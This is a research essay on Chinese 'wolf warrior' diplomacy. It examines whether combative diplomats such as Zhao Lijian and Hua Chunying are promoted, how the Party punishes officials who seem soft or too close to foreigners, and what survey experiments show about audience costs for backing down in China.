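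Outright dismissal is rare. Jost and Li found 118 diplomats whom the Party had removed for disciplinary reasons since 1949. Outside the years 1963 to 1976, which include the Cultural Revolution, they could document only six removals from senior posts. Since the reform era began, the stated reason has mostly been corruption, whereas under Mao it was usually political. (The reason for the removal of Qin Gang, the foreign minister who fell in 2023, was still unclear when they wrote.)

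To check for quiet removals, the study looked for diplomats who had held a senior post for less than two years, when three is typical. Of the 160 it found, nine had died, 19 had reached retirement age and 132 had moved to jobs of comparable status. This rules out a large number of hidden dismissals, but not sidelining. A diplomat can move to a job of equal status with much less influence, which is what many people think happened to Zhao Lijian.

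### Eight careers

Because the statistics stop too early, most arguments about wolf warriors' careers rely on individual cases. Comparing them fairly requires recording the same facts for each: how the official behaved in public, what post came next, whether it carried a higher rank and what reason the government gave. The government almost never gives a reason. Xinhua's *Chinese president appoints new ambassadors* (2026), for example, lists only names and countries.

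| Official | Public conduct | What came next | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao Lijian | Insults and accusations online and at the podium | Boundary and ocean affairs department, January 2023 | None |
| Hua Chunying | Combative spokesperson | Assistant minister, October 2021; later vice-minister | Higher |
| Qin Gang | Sharp-tongued spokesman, then ambassador in Washington | Foreign minister, December 2022 | Higher |
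| Lu Shaye | Questioned the status of former Soviet states on French television | Special representative for European affairs, 2025 | No clear change |
| Xue Jian | Post about cutting off a "dirty neck", November 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Liu Jinsong | Ran Asian affairs during the dispute with Japan | Ambassador to Australia, August 2026 | No clear change |
| Xie Feng | Mostly measured in Washington, sharper before | From vice foreign minister to ambassador in Washington, 2023 | None |
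| Li Chenggang | Trade lawyer whom an American minister accused of making threats | New national title, September 2026 | None |

Zhao's career is the usual example. In August 2019, a month after his quarrel with Susan Rice, he became a deputy head of the ministry's information department, and from February 2020 he was also a spokesperson, according to Caixin's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian Transferred to Ocean Affairs Department* (2023). This looked like a reward for the quarrel. He gained almost 8 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese social network. In January 2023, the ministry moved him to the department that handles borders and the sea, again as a deputy head. NPR (2023) reported that the ministry did not explain why. According to The Diplomat (2023), the move was officially lateral, but analysts read it as a demotion because the department has a low profile.

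China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still listed him as a deputy director-general there in September 2026, so he has stayed at the same level for seven years, through the height of his fame and well after it. Toughness seems to have brought him attention and a better-known post, but no rank above the one he got in 2019.

Even Zhao's 2019 job was less of a prize than it seemed. The information department has five deputy heads, and the latest is Liu Pengyu, formerly spokesman at the embassy in Washington. *原陸駐美使館發言人劉鵬宇 轉任陸外交部新聞司副司長* (United Daily News, 2026) reports that he called the American diplomatic boycott of the 2022 Winter Olympics political manipulation, which is standard language for a Chinese spokesman. In May 2026, he said that China would not stop Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, from entering the country, although it had sanctioned him when he was a senator. Liu got the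 same kind of post as Zhao without becoming a celebrity.

Hua Chunying's career is better evidence that tough diplomats are promoted. *Aggressive Journalistic Questioning and China's "Wolf Warrior Diplomacy"*, an academic study of the Foreign Ministry's press conferences, cites one of her answers from March 2021 as an example of an aggressive response. She became assistant minister that October, at 51, according to Caixin's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Promoted to Assistant Minister* (2021). By March 2026 she was vice minister, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Hua Chunying, Vice Minister of Foreign Affairs, China* (2026).

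But Hua's superiors seem to have picked her out early. The Taipei Times (2020) called her a rising star and noted that she had spent several weeks of 2019 at the Central Party School among officials destined for promotion. The ministry's tone did not turn harsher until the middle of that year. In the same reshuffle that made Hua assistant minister, Deng Li, who is little known abroad, rose from assistant minister to vice-minister after little more than a year in the lower post.

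Qin Gang rose higher than any of them. He had been a ministry spokesman with a reputation for sharp answers, and in the mid-2010s he ran the protocol department, which arranges the leader's meetings and foreign trips, so he spent a lot of time near Xi Jinping. He became foreign minister less than two weeks before Zhao's transfer, as The Japan Times (2023) noted. His promotion could be evidence that Beijing rewards toughness, though Zhao's transfer suggests it was abandoning that approach. Jost and Li say future research should examine personal relationships with the top leader. Since Qin had stopped being a spokesman years before his promotion, his relationship with Xi seems to explain it at least as well as his toughness does.

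Lu Shaye, then ambassador to France, said on French television in April 2023 that former Soviet countries lacked effective status in international law. The remark angered several European governments, and Beijing had to reaffirm that it respected those countries' sovereignty. Lu stayed in Paris for well over a year after that. In 2025 he became China's special representative for European affairs, and Deng Li replaced him as ambassador. Lu was about 60, an age at which many officials of his rank retire, so the new job at least kept him working. China has traditionally given the Paris embassy to officials of vice-minister rank, so he had little room for promotion. His case shows that Beijing will tolerate an embarrassing outburst, but not that it will reward one.

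Xue Jian's post about Japan's prime minister is famous, but whether it affected his career has not been established, so his case is too incomplete to support either side.

Liu Jinsong headed the foreign ministry's Asian affairs department when relations with Tokyo collapsed in late 2025. Chinese media circulated footage of him standing with his hands in his pockets next to a Japanese diplomat who appeared to be bowing. In July 2026, the ministry gave his job to Shen Minjuan, its ambassador to Mongolia, and The Standard reported that his next post had not been announced. A month later, Xi appointed him ambassador to Australia. This was not clearly a reward. Canberra is an important embassy, but Liu had already been ambassador to Afghanistan, and Jost and Li do not list Australia among their examples of posts with vice-minister rank. On their evidence, a director who leaves headquarters for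 an embassy is also moving away from where promotions happen. It may simply have been his turn to go abroad.

### Two officials with a milder reputation

Whether a diplomat who has held more than one job counts as tough often depends on which year one looks at. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington since 2023, usually talks about cooperation and stability there, and his appointment to China's most important embassy could be cited as evidence that mild diplomats do well. But earlier, as a vice foreign minister, he could be harsh. In July 2021, he told Wendy Sherman, the American deputy secretary of state, that relations were at a stalemate because some Americans treated China as an imaginary enemy.

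Li Chenggang is a trade negotiator who rose through the commerce ministry. Global Times' *Li Chenggang appointed as China's international trade representative at ministerial level* lists a law degree, a further degree from Hamburg and long service in departments handling treaties and anti-dumping cases. He became an assistant minister in 2016 and later China's ambassador to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In April 2025, he became trade representative, with the rank of full minister. He rose to this rank in a career spent on agreements and legal disputes. Jost and Li's discouraging results for treaties do not cover his ministry.

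Li Chenggang's appointment in September 2026 attracted attention because it came during talks in New York with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Infobae's *China asciende a su negociador comercial en plenas conversaciones con EE.UU* (2026) called it a promotion in its headline, but his rank did not change. Sing Tao Daily's *李成鋼職銜「升格」 利於協調各部門* (2026) confirms that his old and new posts both carry full minister's rank, and the commerce ministry's *2026 APEC Ministers Responsible for Trade Meeting Held in Suzhou* (2026) had already listed him at that rank in May. His title changed from trade representative "with the Ministry of Commerce", in China Daily's *China's State Council appoints new officials* (2025), to trade representative "of China", in Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026).

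So only the job's title and perhaps its authority changed. Analysts cited by Sing Tao Daily think a national title will help Li coordinate China's ministries and put him on an equal footing with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. If they are right, Beijing strengthened a negotiator's position during talks with the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dealing with Americans hurts an official's standing.

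Li can hardly be called a dove, however. Bessent said in 2025 that Li had turned up in Washington uninvited, used "incendiary" language and was "unhinged". According to Free Malaysia Today's *China's key trade negotiator removed from WTO post* (2025), Li had allegedly threatened that China would cause global chaos if Washington charged docking fees on Chinese ships. China's commerce ministry called Bessent's claims unfounded. Even if they were true, the alleged threat cannot have earned Li his minister's rank, because he gained the rank in April and the threat came in August.

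### Why famous cases mislead

The Star's *China removes top trade negotiator from WTO post* (2025) reports that Li's removal was part of a routine list of ambassadorial changes. He had left for his new job in the spring, and his successor at the WTO had presented her credentials three weeks before the announcement. But the announcement came a few days after Bessent's outburst, and headlines linked the two, suggesting that Beijing had punished Li for upsetting the Americans. In less than a year, the press treated one formality concerning Li as a demotion and another as a promotion, though his rank did not change either time.

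People also choose the cases after they know the outcomes. A tough diplomat who serves a normal term and moves to a normal job attracts little attention, so even the list of tough diplomats is incomplete.

About 13 per cent of the senior diplomats in Jost and Li's data reached vice-minister. At that rate, ten senior diplomats picked at random would have about a three-in-four chance of including at least one who got that far. A list of ten wolf warriors would therefore probably include at least one who reached that rank, even if toughness had no effect on promotion.

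Career success also often came before the toughness that supposedly explains it. Hua was already rising when the tone of Chinese diplomacy changed, and Yang was already on the Politburo when he gave his speech in Alaska. Senior officials have less to fear and more occasions to speak, so seniority can cause toughness, or at least make it visible. Foreign reporters then notice it and make the officials famous.

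Analysts drew different conclusions from Qin's promotion and Zhao's transfer in January 2023. Some thought China was giving up wolf-warrior diplomacy, while others told DW (*Is China pivoting away from 'wolf-warrior' diplomacy?*, 2023) that the personnel changes did not necessarily alter its approach. The moves alone could not show which view was right, because the government had given no reason for either move.

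### The study that would settle it

A good test would begin with a complete list of officials, chosen before anyone knew how their careers went. The list should start at a lower rank than Jost and Li's, with counsellors and deputy department heads, to include people like Zhao. Researchers would follow everyone from about 2012 to the present and record each change of post and rank.

They would then need to measure each person's tone, using tweets, interviews, speeches and newspaper articles as well as press conferences. Few diplomats give press conferences, and the spokespersons who do sound much alike. The people who score this material should not know whether the speaker was later promoted, or they will tend to rate the promoted ones as tougher.

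Any measure of toughness also has to account for provocation, because snapping at a hostile question is different from snapping at a friendly one. *Aggressive Journalistic Questioning* pairs each question with its answer, so a similar method could show which spokespeople are harsher than the questions would lead us to expect. For ambassadors, the natural comparison is with their predecessor or successor at the same embassy. We would learn more from an ambassador who is harsh in Canberra after a mild predecessor than from one who is harsh in a capital where every Chinese ambassador has been harsh.

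With those scores, researchers could run a yearly model like Jost and Li's, adding each diplomat's tone in earlier years and keeping the controls for time abroad and early promise. They should run it separately for the harsh years up to 2022 and the milder years since. Harsh diplomats should do better in both periods if the leadership rewards toughness itself. If it rewards obedience instead, harshness should help while the leadership wants it, then stop helping or start to hurt once the official line softens. Researchers should also record sideways moves and rate how desirable each new post is before looking at who got it, since rank alone would miss a case like Zhao's.

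The main obstacle to testing whether a tough tone helps ambassadors' careers is that so few are promoted to vice-minister. With a 2 per cent chance each year, three or four of the roughly 170 serving ambassadors would reach that rank in a typical year, and only about ten over the whole harsh period. A study of ten promotions could detect an enormous effect of tone but would easily miss a moderate one. Including lower ranks would help because promotions there are more common, though junior diplomats say much less in public.

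Even then, the study would cover only public toughness, because outsiders cannot read the ministry's cables or its records of closed meetings.

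## What happens to officials who look weak or too close to foreigners

Chinese diplomats may fear looking weak even if looking tough does little to get them promoted. A diplomat who seems too accommodating to Americans risks mockery from the public, suspicion from the officials who police loyalty, and removal or prosecution by the Party. Accounts of wolf-warrior diplomacy often treat these risks as one. The public clearly mocks diplomats for seeming soft, but the evidence that the Party has removed or prosecuted them for it is much weaker.

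### Calcium tablets and accusations of treason

Citizens who thought the foreign ministry spineless reportedly mailed it calcium tablets to strengthen its bones. Peter Martin and others who write about the ministry repeat the story. Both the story and the ministry's nickname among nationalists, the "ministry of traitors", are older than wolf-warrior diplomacy. The usual versions don't identify the senders or give the number of parcels, so the story is better evidence of the ministry's reputation than of any organised campaign. The insult was also aimed at the ministry as a whole, and does not go on any individual official's personnel record.

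One of the clearest cases of Chinese officials suffering for a concession to the United States came in 1999. That April, Premier Zhu Rongji offered large trade concessions in Washington, hoping to secure American support for China's entry to the WTO. President Clinton turned the deal down, and American negotiators then published a list of what China had offered. Critics in China called Zhu a traitor, and his chief negotiator, Long Yongtu, faced similar abuse. However, the two countries signed an agreement that November, Long kept his job, and Zhu stayed in office until his term ended in 2003.

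Online nationalists have also attacked people for arguing for moderation. Wu Jianmin, a former ambassador to France who favoured cooperation with the United States, criticised the nationalist newspaper Global Times in 2016, and its editor publicly rebuked him. When Wu died in a car crash that June, some nationalists celebrated on social media. Wu had already retired, as had Cui Tiankai when he criticised the wolf-warrior style. Serving diplomats rarely say such things in public, so few cases could show how the abuse affects a career.

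Scholars have more freedom to disagree, but the state can silence them. In March 2022, the Shanghai scholar Hu Wei published an essay urging Beijing to break with Vladimir Putin, partly to avoid isolation by the United States and its allies. Chinese censors blocked the website that had published it. Scholars can also get into trouble for boasting about China's strength. In 2018, alumni of Tsinghua University called for the dismissal of Hu Angang, an economist who had claimed that China had already overtaken the United States. They thought his claims had misled the country.

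People are publicly shamed for seeming soft, but in these cases the shaming did not end a serving official's career. An official has more to fear if his superiors agree with the critics, and superiors have their own reasons to distrust people who get on well with foreigners.

### The rules on meeting foreigners

Chinese diplomats normally meet foreigners in pairs. Martin traces the practice to the ministry's early years and explains that it lets each diplomat report on the other. Scholars who advise the government face similar controls. In 2021, Jia Qingguo, a Peking University professor and member of China's top political advisory body, complained about rules that required academics to get approval before meeting foreigners, bring a colleague and file a report afterwards. He argued that the rules left the government with worse advice.

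Under the Party's disciplinary regulations, revised in December 2023, a Party member working in foreign affairs who breaks the rules on contact with foreign people or organisations can receive a warning, a serious warning or dismissal from Party posts. Members of a delegation abroad who leave the group without permission face the same penalties. Senior cadres must also report their private trips abroad, any spouse or child who has emigrated and any child who has married a foreigner. The state secrets law, as revised in 2024, requires people who handle secrets to get approval before travelling abroad.

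The evidence for these rules is solid because they are public. They concern contact, family and secrecy, and an official can break them even if he is rude to Americans.

The revised Anti-Espionage Law, which took effect on 1 July 2023, made contact with foreigners riskier for officials. The earlier law concentrated on state secrets and intelligence, while the revised one also covers other documents, data and materials related to "national security and interests", without defining those interests. It treats attaching oneself to a spy organisation or its agents as espionage, and it lets investigators inspect a suspect's electronic devices. It also makes each state body responsible for preventing espionage in its own workplace. A department head therefore has a reason to discourage his staff from meeting foreigners even if he trusts them, since he may have to answer for their conduct.

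Ordinary diplomacy remains legal, but the authorities could punish contact with foreigners even without the wider law. Security officers detained Dong Yuyu, a senior editor at the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, in February 2022 while he was having lunch with a Japanese diplomat in Beijing. In November 2024, a court sentenced him to seven years in prison for espionage. According to his family, the judgment treated the Japanese diplomats he had met as agents of a spy organisation. As a journalist, Dong had openly met foreign diplomats, including Americans, for years. Officials who read about his case learn that meetings accepted for years can later be used as evidence against them.

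The Party's suspicion has some basis. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston found that Chinese representatives who worked in international organisations came to support more cooperative policies, including on arms control. Someone in Beijing could see that change as either learning or disloyalty.

### Security officials in diplomatic posts

The Party's discipline commission keeps a team inside the foreign ministry. In July 2026, United Daily News reported that the ministry's website now listed Li Qian as the team's head, a post that also gives him a seat on the ministry's Party committee. The post had been empty for some time after his predecessor, Zhang Ji, left at the start of the year.

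The Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao identified Li as a former vice-minister of state security. If so, a former intelligence official now investigates diplomats. The evidence for the identification is an August 2025 Vietnamese press report that Vietnam's public security minister had received a Chinese vice-minister of state security named Li Qian. The name is common, and the ministry's listing, as United Daily News describes it, does not mention a career in intelligence. Li's appointment is well established, but his background has not been officially confirmed.

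Liu Haixing's appointment as head of the Party's International Liaison Department in September 2025 is better documented. He had been a senior official in the office of the Central National Security Commission, the Party body that coordinates security policy. But he is also a career diplomat and the son of one, so he was hardly an outsider sent to police diplomats.

Both moves fit a wider pattern. Greitens (2023), in *New Leaders in “National” Security after China’s 20th Party Congress*, judged that experience in security work was becoming a more important requirement for reaching the top of Chinese politics. If security officials get more of the senior posts, diplomats will more often answer to people trained to see friendships with foreigners as a vulnerability.

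### What earlier purges taught diplomats

Chinese leaders have punished officials for softness toward the United States, though the clearest case is more than sixty years old. In 1962, Wang Jiaxiang, head of the International Liaison Department, proposed easing tension with the United States, the Soviet Union and India and spending less on foreign revolutions. China was recovering from famine and was too weak to confront so many enemies. Mao Zedong attacked the proposal as appeasement, and Wang lost his influence. Wang's advice, Mao's objection and the damage to Wang's career are all on record, which is not true of the recent cases.

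Other diplomats were purged for reasons that had little to do with foreign policy. Zhang Wentian, a vice foreign minister, criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign, at a Party meeting in 1959. Mao purged him, and the ministry turned on people who had been close to him. Its staff could see that ties to a disgraced patron were as dangerous as anything they had said to a foreigner.

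The Cultural Revolution then made almost any foreign connection a liability. Beijing recalled nearly all its ambassadors, and junior staff denounced and beat their superiors. *The Time Chinese Diplomats Were Sent to the Camps*, an excerpt from Martin's history of the ministry, describes how the Party sent many diplomats to the countryside for manual labour and political study. In his account, the lasting lesson was to stay close to the approved line and never be alone with a foreigner. The purges also discouraged diplomats from sending their leaders unwelcome information.

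Militancy did not protect diplomats either. Yao Dengshan, a diplomat whom Indonesia expelled in 1967, came home a hero and helped radicals seize control of the foreign ministry that summer. After the leadership turned against the radicals, he went to prison. A diplomat who studied these careers would learn to avoid the wrong side of the next campaign, whichever side that was, but not necessarily to be tough.

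### Qin Gang

Qin Gang's removal as foreign minister in 2023 is the most famous recent case. He had held the post for less than six months when he last appeared in public, on 25 June. The ministry cited his health when he missed a regional meeting in July. On 25 July, the legislature replaced him with Wang Yi and gave no reason. In October, he lost his other government title, state councillor.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2023 that senior officials had been told the Party was investigating an extramarital affair. Qin reportedly had the affair while he was ambassador in Washington, and it reportedly led to the birth of a child in the United States. Investigators were reportedly examining whether it had compromised national security. If this is right, the problem was a foreign connection and possible leverage over a man who knew a great deal. Nothing in the report suggests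 that he had been too gentle with Americans in negotiations.

The Party seems to have treated Qin Gang less harshly than officials it prosecutes. In July 2024, the Central Committee accepted his resignation as a member and still called him "comrade". The Washington Post later reported that he held a nominal job at a publishing house linked to the foreign ministry. But by April 2026, the ministry had removed him from its website's list of former foreign ministers, according to United Daily News. It is still unknown whether the affair was the whole reason for his removal from office or gave rivals a chance to bring down someone who had risen unusually fast.

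### Liu Jianchao

Liu Jianchao's case is the easiest to read as punishment for moderation. As head of the International Liaison Department, he visited the United States in January 2024, met Antony Blinken and told an American audience that China did not want to overturn the existing world order. Many foreign observers expected him to become foreign minister.

In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had taken Liu away for questioning after he returned from a work trip abroad in late July. The government did not explain his absence. In September, it announced that Liu Haixing had replaced him, again without giving a reason.

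Liu's job involved speaking moderately and meeting Americans often, and Beijing let him continue for more than a year after his American trip. He had also worked in the discipline system, where he helped run the hunt for corrupt officials who had fled overseas. That work gave him enemies and access to sensitive files, either of which could matter more than his manner. Beijing has not published a charge, so corruption, a security breach, factional trouble and excessive warmth toward foreigners are all guesses.

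### Sun Weidong

Sun Weidong became a vice foreign minister in November 2022, according to Xinhua's *State Council appoints official* (2022). The government announced his removal on 14 April 2026. The official notice gave no reason, according to the Tribune's *Former Chinese envoy to India removed as vice-foreign minister*. The ministry had already taken his biography off its page of senior officials, although he had attended talks with the Philippines on 28 March, as United Daily News found on the ministry's site. Express News, a Pakistani outlet, puts his last public appearance on 13 March, about a month before the announcement.

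The notice looked odd partly because of Sun's age. Officials of his rank usually retire at 60, though diplomats can stay on, and United Daily News reported that he would not turn 60 until September, about five months after the notice. The same notice removed a deputy head of the railway administration who had turned 60 the previous November. A separate United Daily News report on Sun's removal gives his age as 60, which would make his departure less unusual.

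United Daily News relayed a rumour that Sun's superiors were unhappy with his work during the American and Israeli war with Iran. He had supposedly failed to keep the leadership informed and done too little to give China an active role. Sun oversaw Asian affairs and had been ambassador to Pakistan, which had become important to the diplomacy around the war. The paper said there was no word of corruption or a breach of the rules on foreign contact. It also noted that Sun, unlike Qin, still appeared on the ministry's list of former office-holders, which people took as a sign that his trouble was not serious.

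If the rumour is true, Sun was removed for being passive, not for being soft on the United States, and a more cautious diplomat would have been in even greater danger. The Tribune instead groups his removal with the many abrupt dismissals that observers connect with Xi's anti-corruption campaign and political reshuffles, but it offers no evidence that Sun himself was corrupt.

An unexplained personnel change is, by itself, weak evidence that an official is in trouble. Reuters' *China's foreign ministry replaces Asian affairs chief* (2026) reported Liu Jinsong's replacement that July, when the government had not announced his next post either. Sun's case looks more like a real removal because the government formally dismissed him and the ministry quickly deleted his biography, but neither step reveals what he had done.

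### Which danger is greater?

None of the three recent removals can count as punishment for softness. Qin's reported offence involved a private relationship and possible security risks, Sun's was poor performance, and Liu's is unknown. Few senior diplomats have been removed for disciplinary reasons since the Cultural Revolution, so there are not enough other cases to show whether softness is punished.

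Chinese officials in general, not just diplomats, have reason to fear investigation. According to Express News, Chinese authorities opened more than a million corruption cases in the year before Sun's removal and punished about 938,000 people, most of them presumably junior. High rank offers little protection. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) counted only two members of the seven-man Central Military Commission still in good political standing that January, Xi and the discipline chief. The others included Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, and the general who had once been his boss in weapons procurement. An official watching this would worry much more about his past contracts, bosses and friends than about sounding too polite to an American.

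The evidence therefore better supports the rival view that officials fear being accused of disloyalty, charged with corruption or linked to a faction more than they fear looking soft. That view fits the written rules, the reported reasons for recent removals and the scale of the purges outside diplomacy.

Announced offences are imperfect evidence because the Party chooses what to announce. Investigators can find a financial or personal offence in many careers, so the stated offence may explain how an official fell but not why he was investigated. A superior who thought a diplomat had conceded too much could accuse him of failing to carry out the centre's decisions, or start asking about his foreign friends. The diplomat might then be punished for softness under a different charge. Wang Jiaxiang's case shows that this can happen when the top leader objects to an official's advice. Nobody has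 shown that it happens to negotiators now.

### Why the two fears look alike from across the table

A private dinner with an American diplomat is dangerous for a Chinese official, who could look disloyal or soft. Investigators may later suspect him of disclosing information, and no colleague can confirm that he held firm. He can avoid both problems by declining or by bringing a colleague who takes notes.

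Reading from an approved text also protects a negotiator, because he can prove afterwards that he revealed and conceded nothing. If he improvises, even a harmless phrase might hint at a disagreement in Beijing or sound like an offer, and he will have to explain it to people who were not in the room. A foreigner who asks "what if we did it this way?" is asking him to take a personal risk when most of the benefit will go to his government.

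Fear of looking soft gives a diplomat a reason to be loud, and it ought to be strongest on contested subjects, in front of an audience and with Americans. A diplomat who fears suspicion is better off silent than insulting, and should be guarded even with friendly countries and on dull technical subjects. The controls on academics point toward fear of suspicion, since they restrict contact whether or not the subject is contentious. Chinese ambassadors' tweets point the same way, since most ambassadors stayed bland during the harshest years.

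American officials who meet a Chinese counterpart reading from a script usually cannot tell what he is afraid of, or whether he is afraid at all. He may have no authority to say anything else. They could compare his behaviour with how he acts in an authorised informal session, with the same colleagues present but no public statement to follow. If he loosens up, concern about the public audience was probably holding him back. If he stays just as guarded, he more likely has limited authority or is wary because a report on the meeting has to be written.

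## Whether the Chinese public rewards toughness and punishes retreat

An audience cost is the domestic political damage a leader suffers for making a threat or claim and then backing down. Political scientists developed the idea mainly for democracies, where voters can remove a leader who backs down. Chinese citizens cannot vote Xi Jinping out, so he faces audience costs only if the public can hurt him in some other way.

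The most obvious way for the public to punish retreat is unrest. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that anti-foreign protests are risky for an authoritarian government and politically damaging to repress. A leader who allows them therefore shows foreigners that a concession would now hurt him at home, while stopping them shows that he wants to settle. Beijing let crowds attack the American embassy in 1999 after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but it kept students off the streets after the plane collision of 2001.

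Citizens can also complain in milder ways. In *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, Li and Chen (2018) asked Chinese people who disapproved of their government's conduct in an imaginary crisis what they would do. About 52 per cent said they would forward relevant posts online, 23 per cent would write comments and 24 per cent would do nothing. Forwarding a post is a small act, and people don't always do what they say they would in a survey. But the government monitors social media closely, and Li and Chen think it has reason to fear that online anger will turn into street protest.

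Public anger over a retreat could hurt an individual official even if the leader is safe. A leader facing that anger would want someone else to take the blame, and the official who spoke at the meeting is a convenient choice. Nationalists can name him and share a clip in which he looks meek. His superiors may then treat the uproar as proof that he handled the meeting badly, whether or not he made the decision that caused it. Critics abused the trade negotiator Long Yongtu in 1999, but he kept his job.

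No experiment described below tests this step. Researchers have asked Chinese people what they think of their government or leader after a retreat, but not whether they would want the negotiator punished.

### How diplomats and online nationalists encourage each other

Public praise, like public anger, can influence diplomats. Sullivan and Wang argued in 2023 that online nationalists and diplomats encourage each other. When a diplomat attacks a foreign critic and nationalists cheer, he and his colleagues have a reason to do it again. Nationalists can also take an official's harsh language as permission to use it themselves. This could happen without an order from Beijing or any fear of punishment. Zhao Lijian's millions of Weibo followers show how large the approving audience could be.

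Diplomats' tweets reach readers in China even though Twitter is blocked there. *"Wolf warrior" diplomacy* (Brugier, 2021), a paper for the French defence ministry's research institute, describes how Chinese users translate the tweets and share them on Weibo and WeChat, while state television discusses them. In January 2021, the People's Daily ran a Weibo campaign that quoted Hua Chunying and Zhao and suggested that Covid-19 had come from Fort Detrick, an American military laboratory. Brugier concludes that the real target of wolf-warrior diplomacy is Chinese people, at home and overseas, and that it aims to make the Party look legitimate to them.

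Diplomats' tweets reach the Chinese public by a well-documented route, but this doesn't show that the diplomats intended them to. State media can reuse in China a tweet that a diplomat wrote for foreigners. Censors also choose which quarrels the public sees, so a diplomat cannot count on domestic fame unless the state allows it.

Duan divides the domestic motives for wolf-warrior diplomacy into individual motives, such as promotion or fame; institutional motives, such as the Party's pressure on the ministry; and diversionary motives. The spokespersons' similar tone fits the institutional motive best, though the few very aggressive Twitter accounts suggest that individual motives may also play some part. If the motive is diversionary, the leadership wants the public to think about foreign enemies instead of problems at home, so harshness should increase when things are going badly in China.

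Diversion is harder to assess because China's domestic troubles and its quarrels with the United States often coincide. There is also some doubt about how well it works. An undated conference paper, *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?*, draws on a survey experiment and more than 800,000 Weibo posts by state-affiliated media. It argues that attacks on foreign rivals make people afraid of democratic reform but do not necessarily make them like their government more. That helps the Party, but less than Brugier's account implies.

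### Testing audience costs on Chinese citizens

Li and Chen ran the most detailed test with published numbers. In 2014, they showed 3,261 Chinese adults a story in which one country invades its neighbour, copying an American experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz. A fifth of the respondents read that China stayed out. The others read that China made a threat or went further, and then backed down. The audience cost is a simple subtraction:

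audience cost = % disapproving after a threat and retreat − % disapproving after staying out

Participants were randomly assigned a version to read, so the difference between the groups should reflect the broken threat and not who was in each group. The table gives the results in percentage points, with Tomz's American results for comparison.

| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval, China | Rise in disapproval, United States |
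|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed military force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and lost soldiers | 13 | 32 |

An empty threat therefore lowers public approval of the Chinese government, though less than it lowers approval of an American president. Americans became angrier the further their government had gone before retreating, whereas Chinese respondents minded a retreat less after a show of force than after words alone. Li and Chen suspect that the Chinese public gives its government credit for showing force. They also found that most of the new disapproval came from people who would otherwise have been neutral, and that the government's supporters hardly changed their views.

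Backing down raised disapproval by 11 points among survey respondents outside the Party but by only 6.3 points among Party members. The people who decide diplomats' careers are Party members, so they may be more forgiving of retreat than the public is. But the members surveyed were ordinary ones, not officials who supervise diplomats, and the groups were small enough that the gap may be partly due to chance.

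These figures may not represent the whole country, because the respondents came from an online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole. The estimate for verbal threats was also unstable. It rose from 5.6 points in February 2014 to 14 points that October, and the first figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

China is also unlikely to fight over one unnamed country's invasion of another, so in May 2015 Li and Chen gave another 2,114 people a story about a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval rose by 7.3 points if China promised troops and never sent them, and by 10 points if it sent them and then pulled them out. When asked why, about 62 per cent of those who disapproved mentioned China's reputation and credibility. They objected to a broken promise, which is different from wanting China to be aggressive. By the same logic,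 a Chinese government that signed an agreement with the United States might lose support by breaking it.

### Which retreats the public forgives

A leader can reduce the loss of public approval from backing down by choosing the right justification. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2017) tested five ways to justify backing down in a 2015 survey experiment about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Four of them raised the leader's approval above its level when he made concessions without such a justification: turning to economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation, citing the damage that conflict would do to China's development, and accepting United Nations mediation.

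In the fifth version, China backed down because the United States had made military threats. Approval fell below that baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks. A concession that the public would accept as China's own choice can be humiliating if Washington forces it. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, American threats meant to force a retreat may make it harder for them to back down.

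The government's rhetoric also affects how the public judges a retreat. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one with an invented scenario and one that reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by promising success later, or when it recalled past injustices by foreign powers.

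The most useful result here is the difference between explicit and vague threats. When the government makes an explicit threat, the public knows what to expect and can see if it doesn't happen. A vague statement such as "China will not tolerate this" commits the government to nothing in particular, but people still seem to enjoy hearing it. Much wolf-warrior language is either vague in this way or simply abusive, so it contains no specific commitment that a spokesperson could be accused of breaking.

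Experiments about trade give similar results on a subject closer to what Chinese and American officials negotiate. During the trade war, Quek and John Koo tested "win frames", in which a government that backs down tells its people that it has won. According to the summary in the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members*, some of these frames convinced Chinese respondents and reduced the political damage from de-escalating. But when the American government also claimed victory, it could undo Beijing's efforts, even if the Americans were the ones backing down.

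Public support for concessions also depends on timing. *The Problem of Sanctions Relief*, an unpublished study with experiments in both countries, found that Chinese respondents were more willing to accept concessions to the United States if Washington lifted its sanctions immediately. American respondents wanted to keep sanctions until China had carried out its concessions. Each public wants the other side to go first, so negotiators are left looking for steps both governments can take at the same time.

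The newest of these studies, Quek and Yeung's *Deescalating a Trade War* (2026), has more hopeful results. It used matching experiments in China and the United States in which one country cut tariffs and the other chose whether to respond. Chinese respondents preferred to respond to an American cut, with between 77 and 84 per cent approving whether China's cut was smaller, equal or larger. But support among Chinese respondents fell sharply when China went first and the United States gave back less, which they seem to have seen as taking advantage of China's concession.

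*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China, which found that American protectionism made Chinese people less supportive of trade. Parallel experiments found the same effect on support for cooperation on technology. Part of the effect came from a wish to retaliate against the United States in particular. The Chinese public's attitude to a deal therefore depends partly on what Washington has just done, so a poll taken when relations are calm may not reflect opinion when they are tense.

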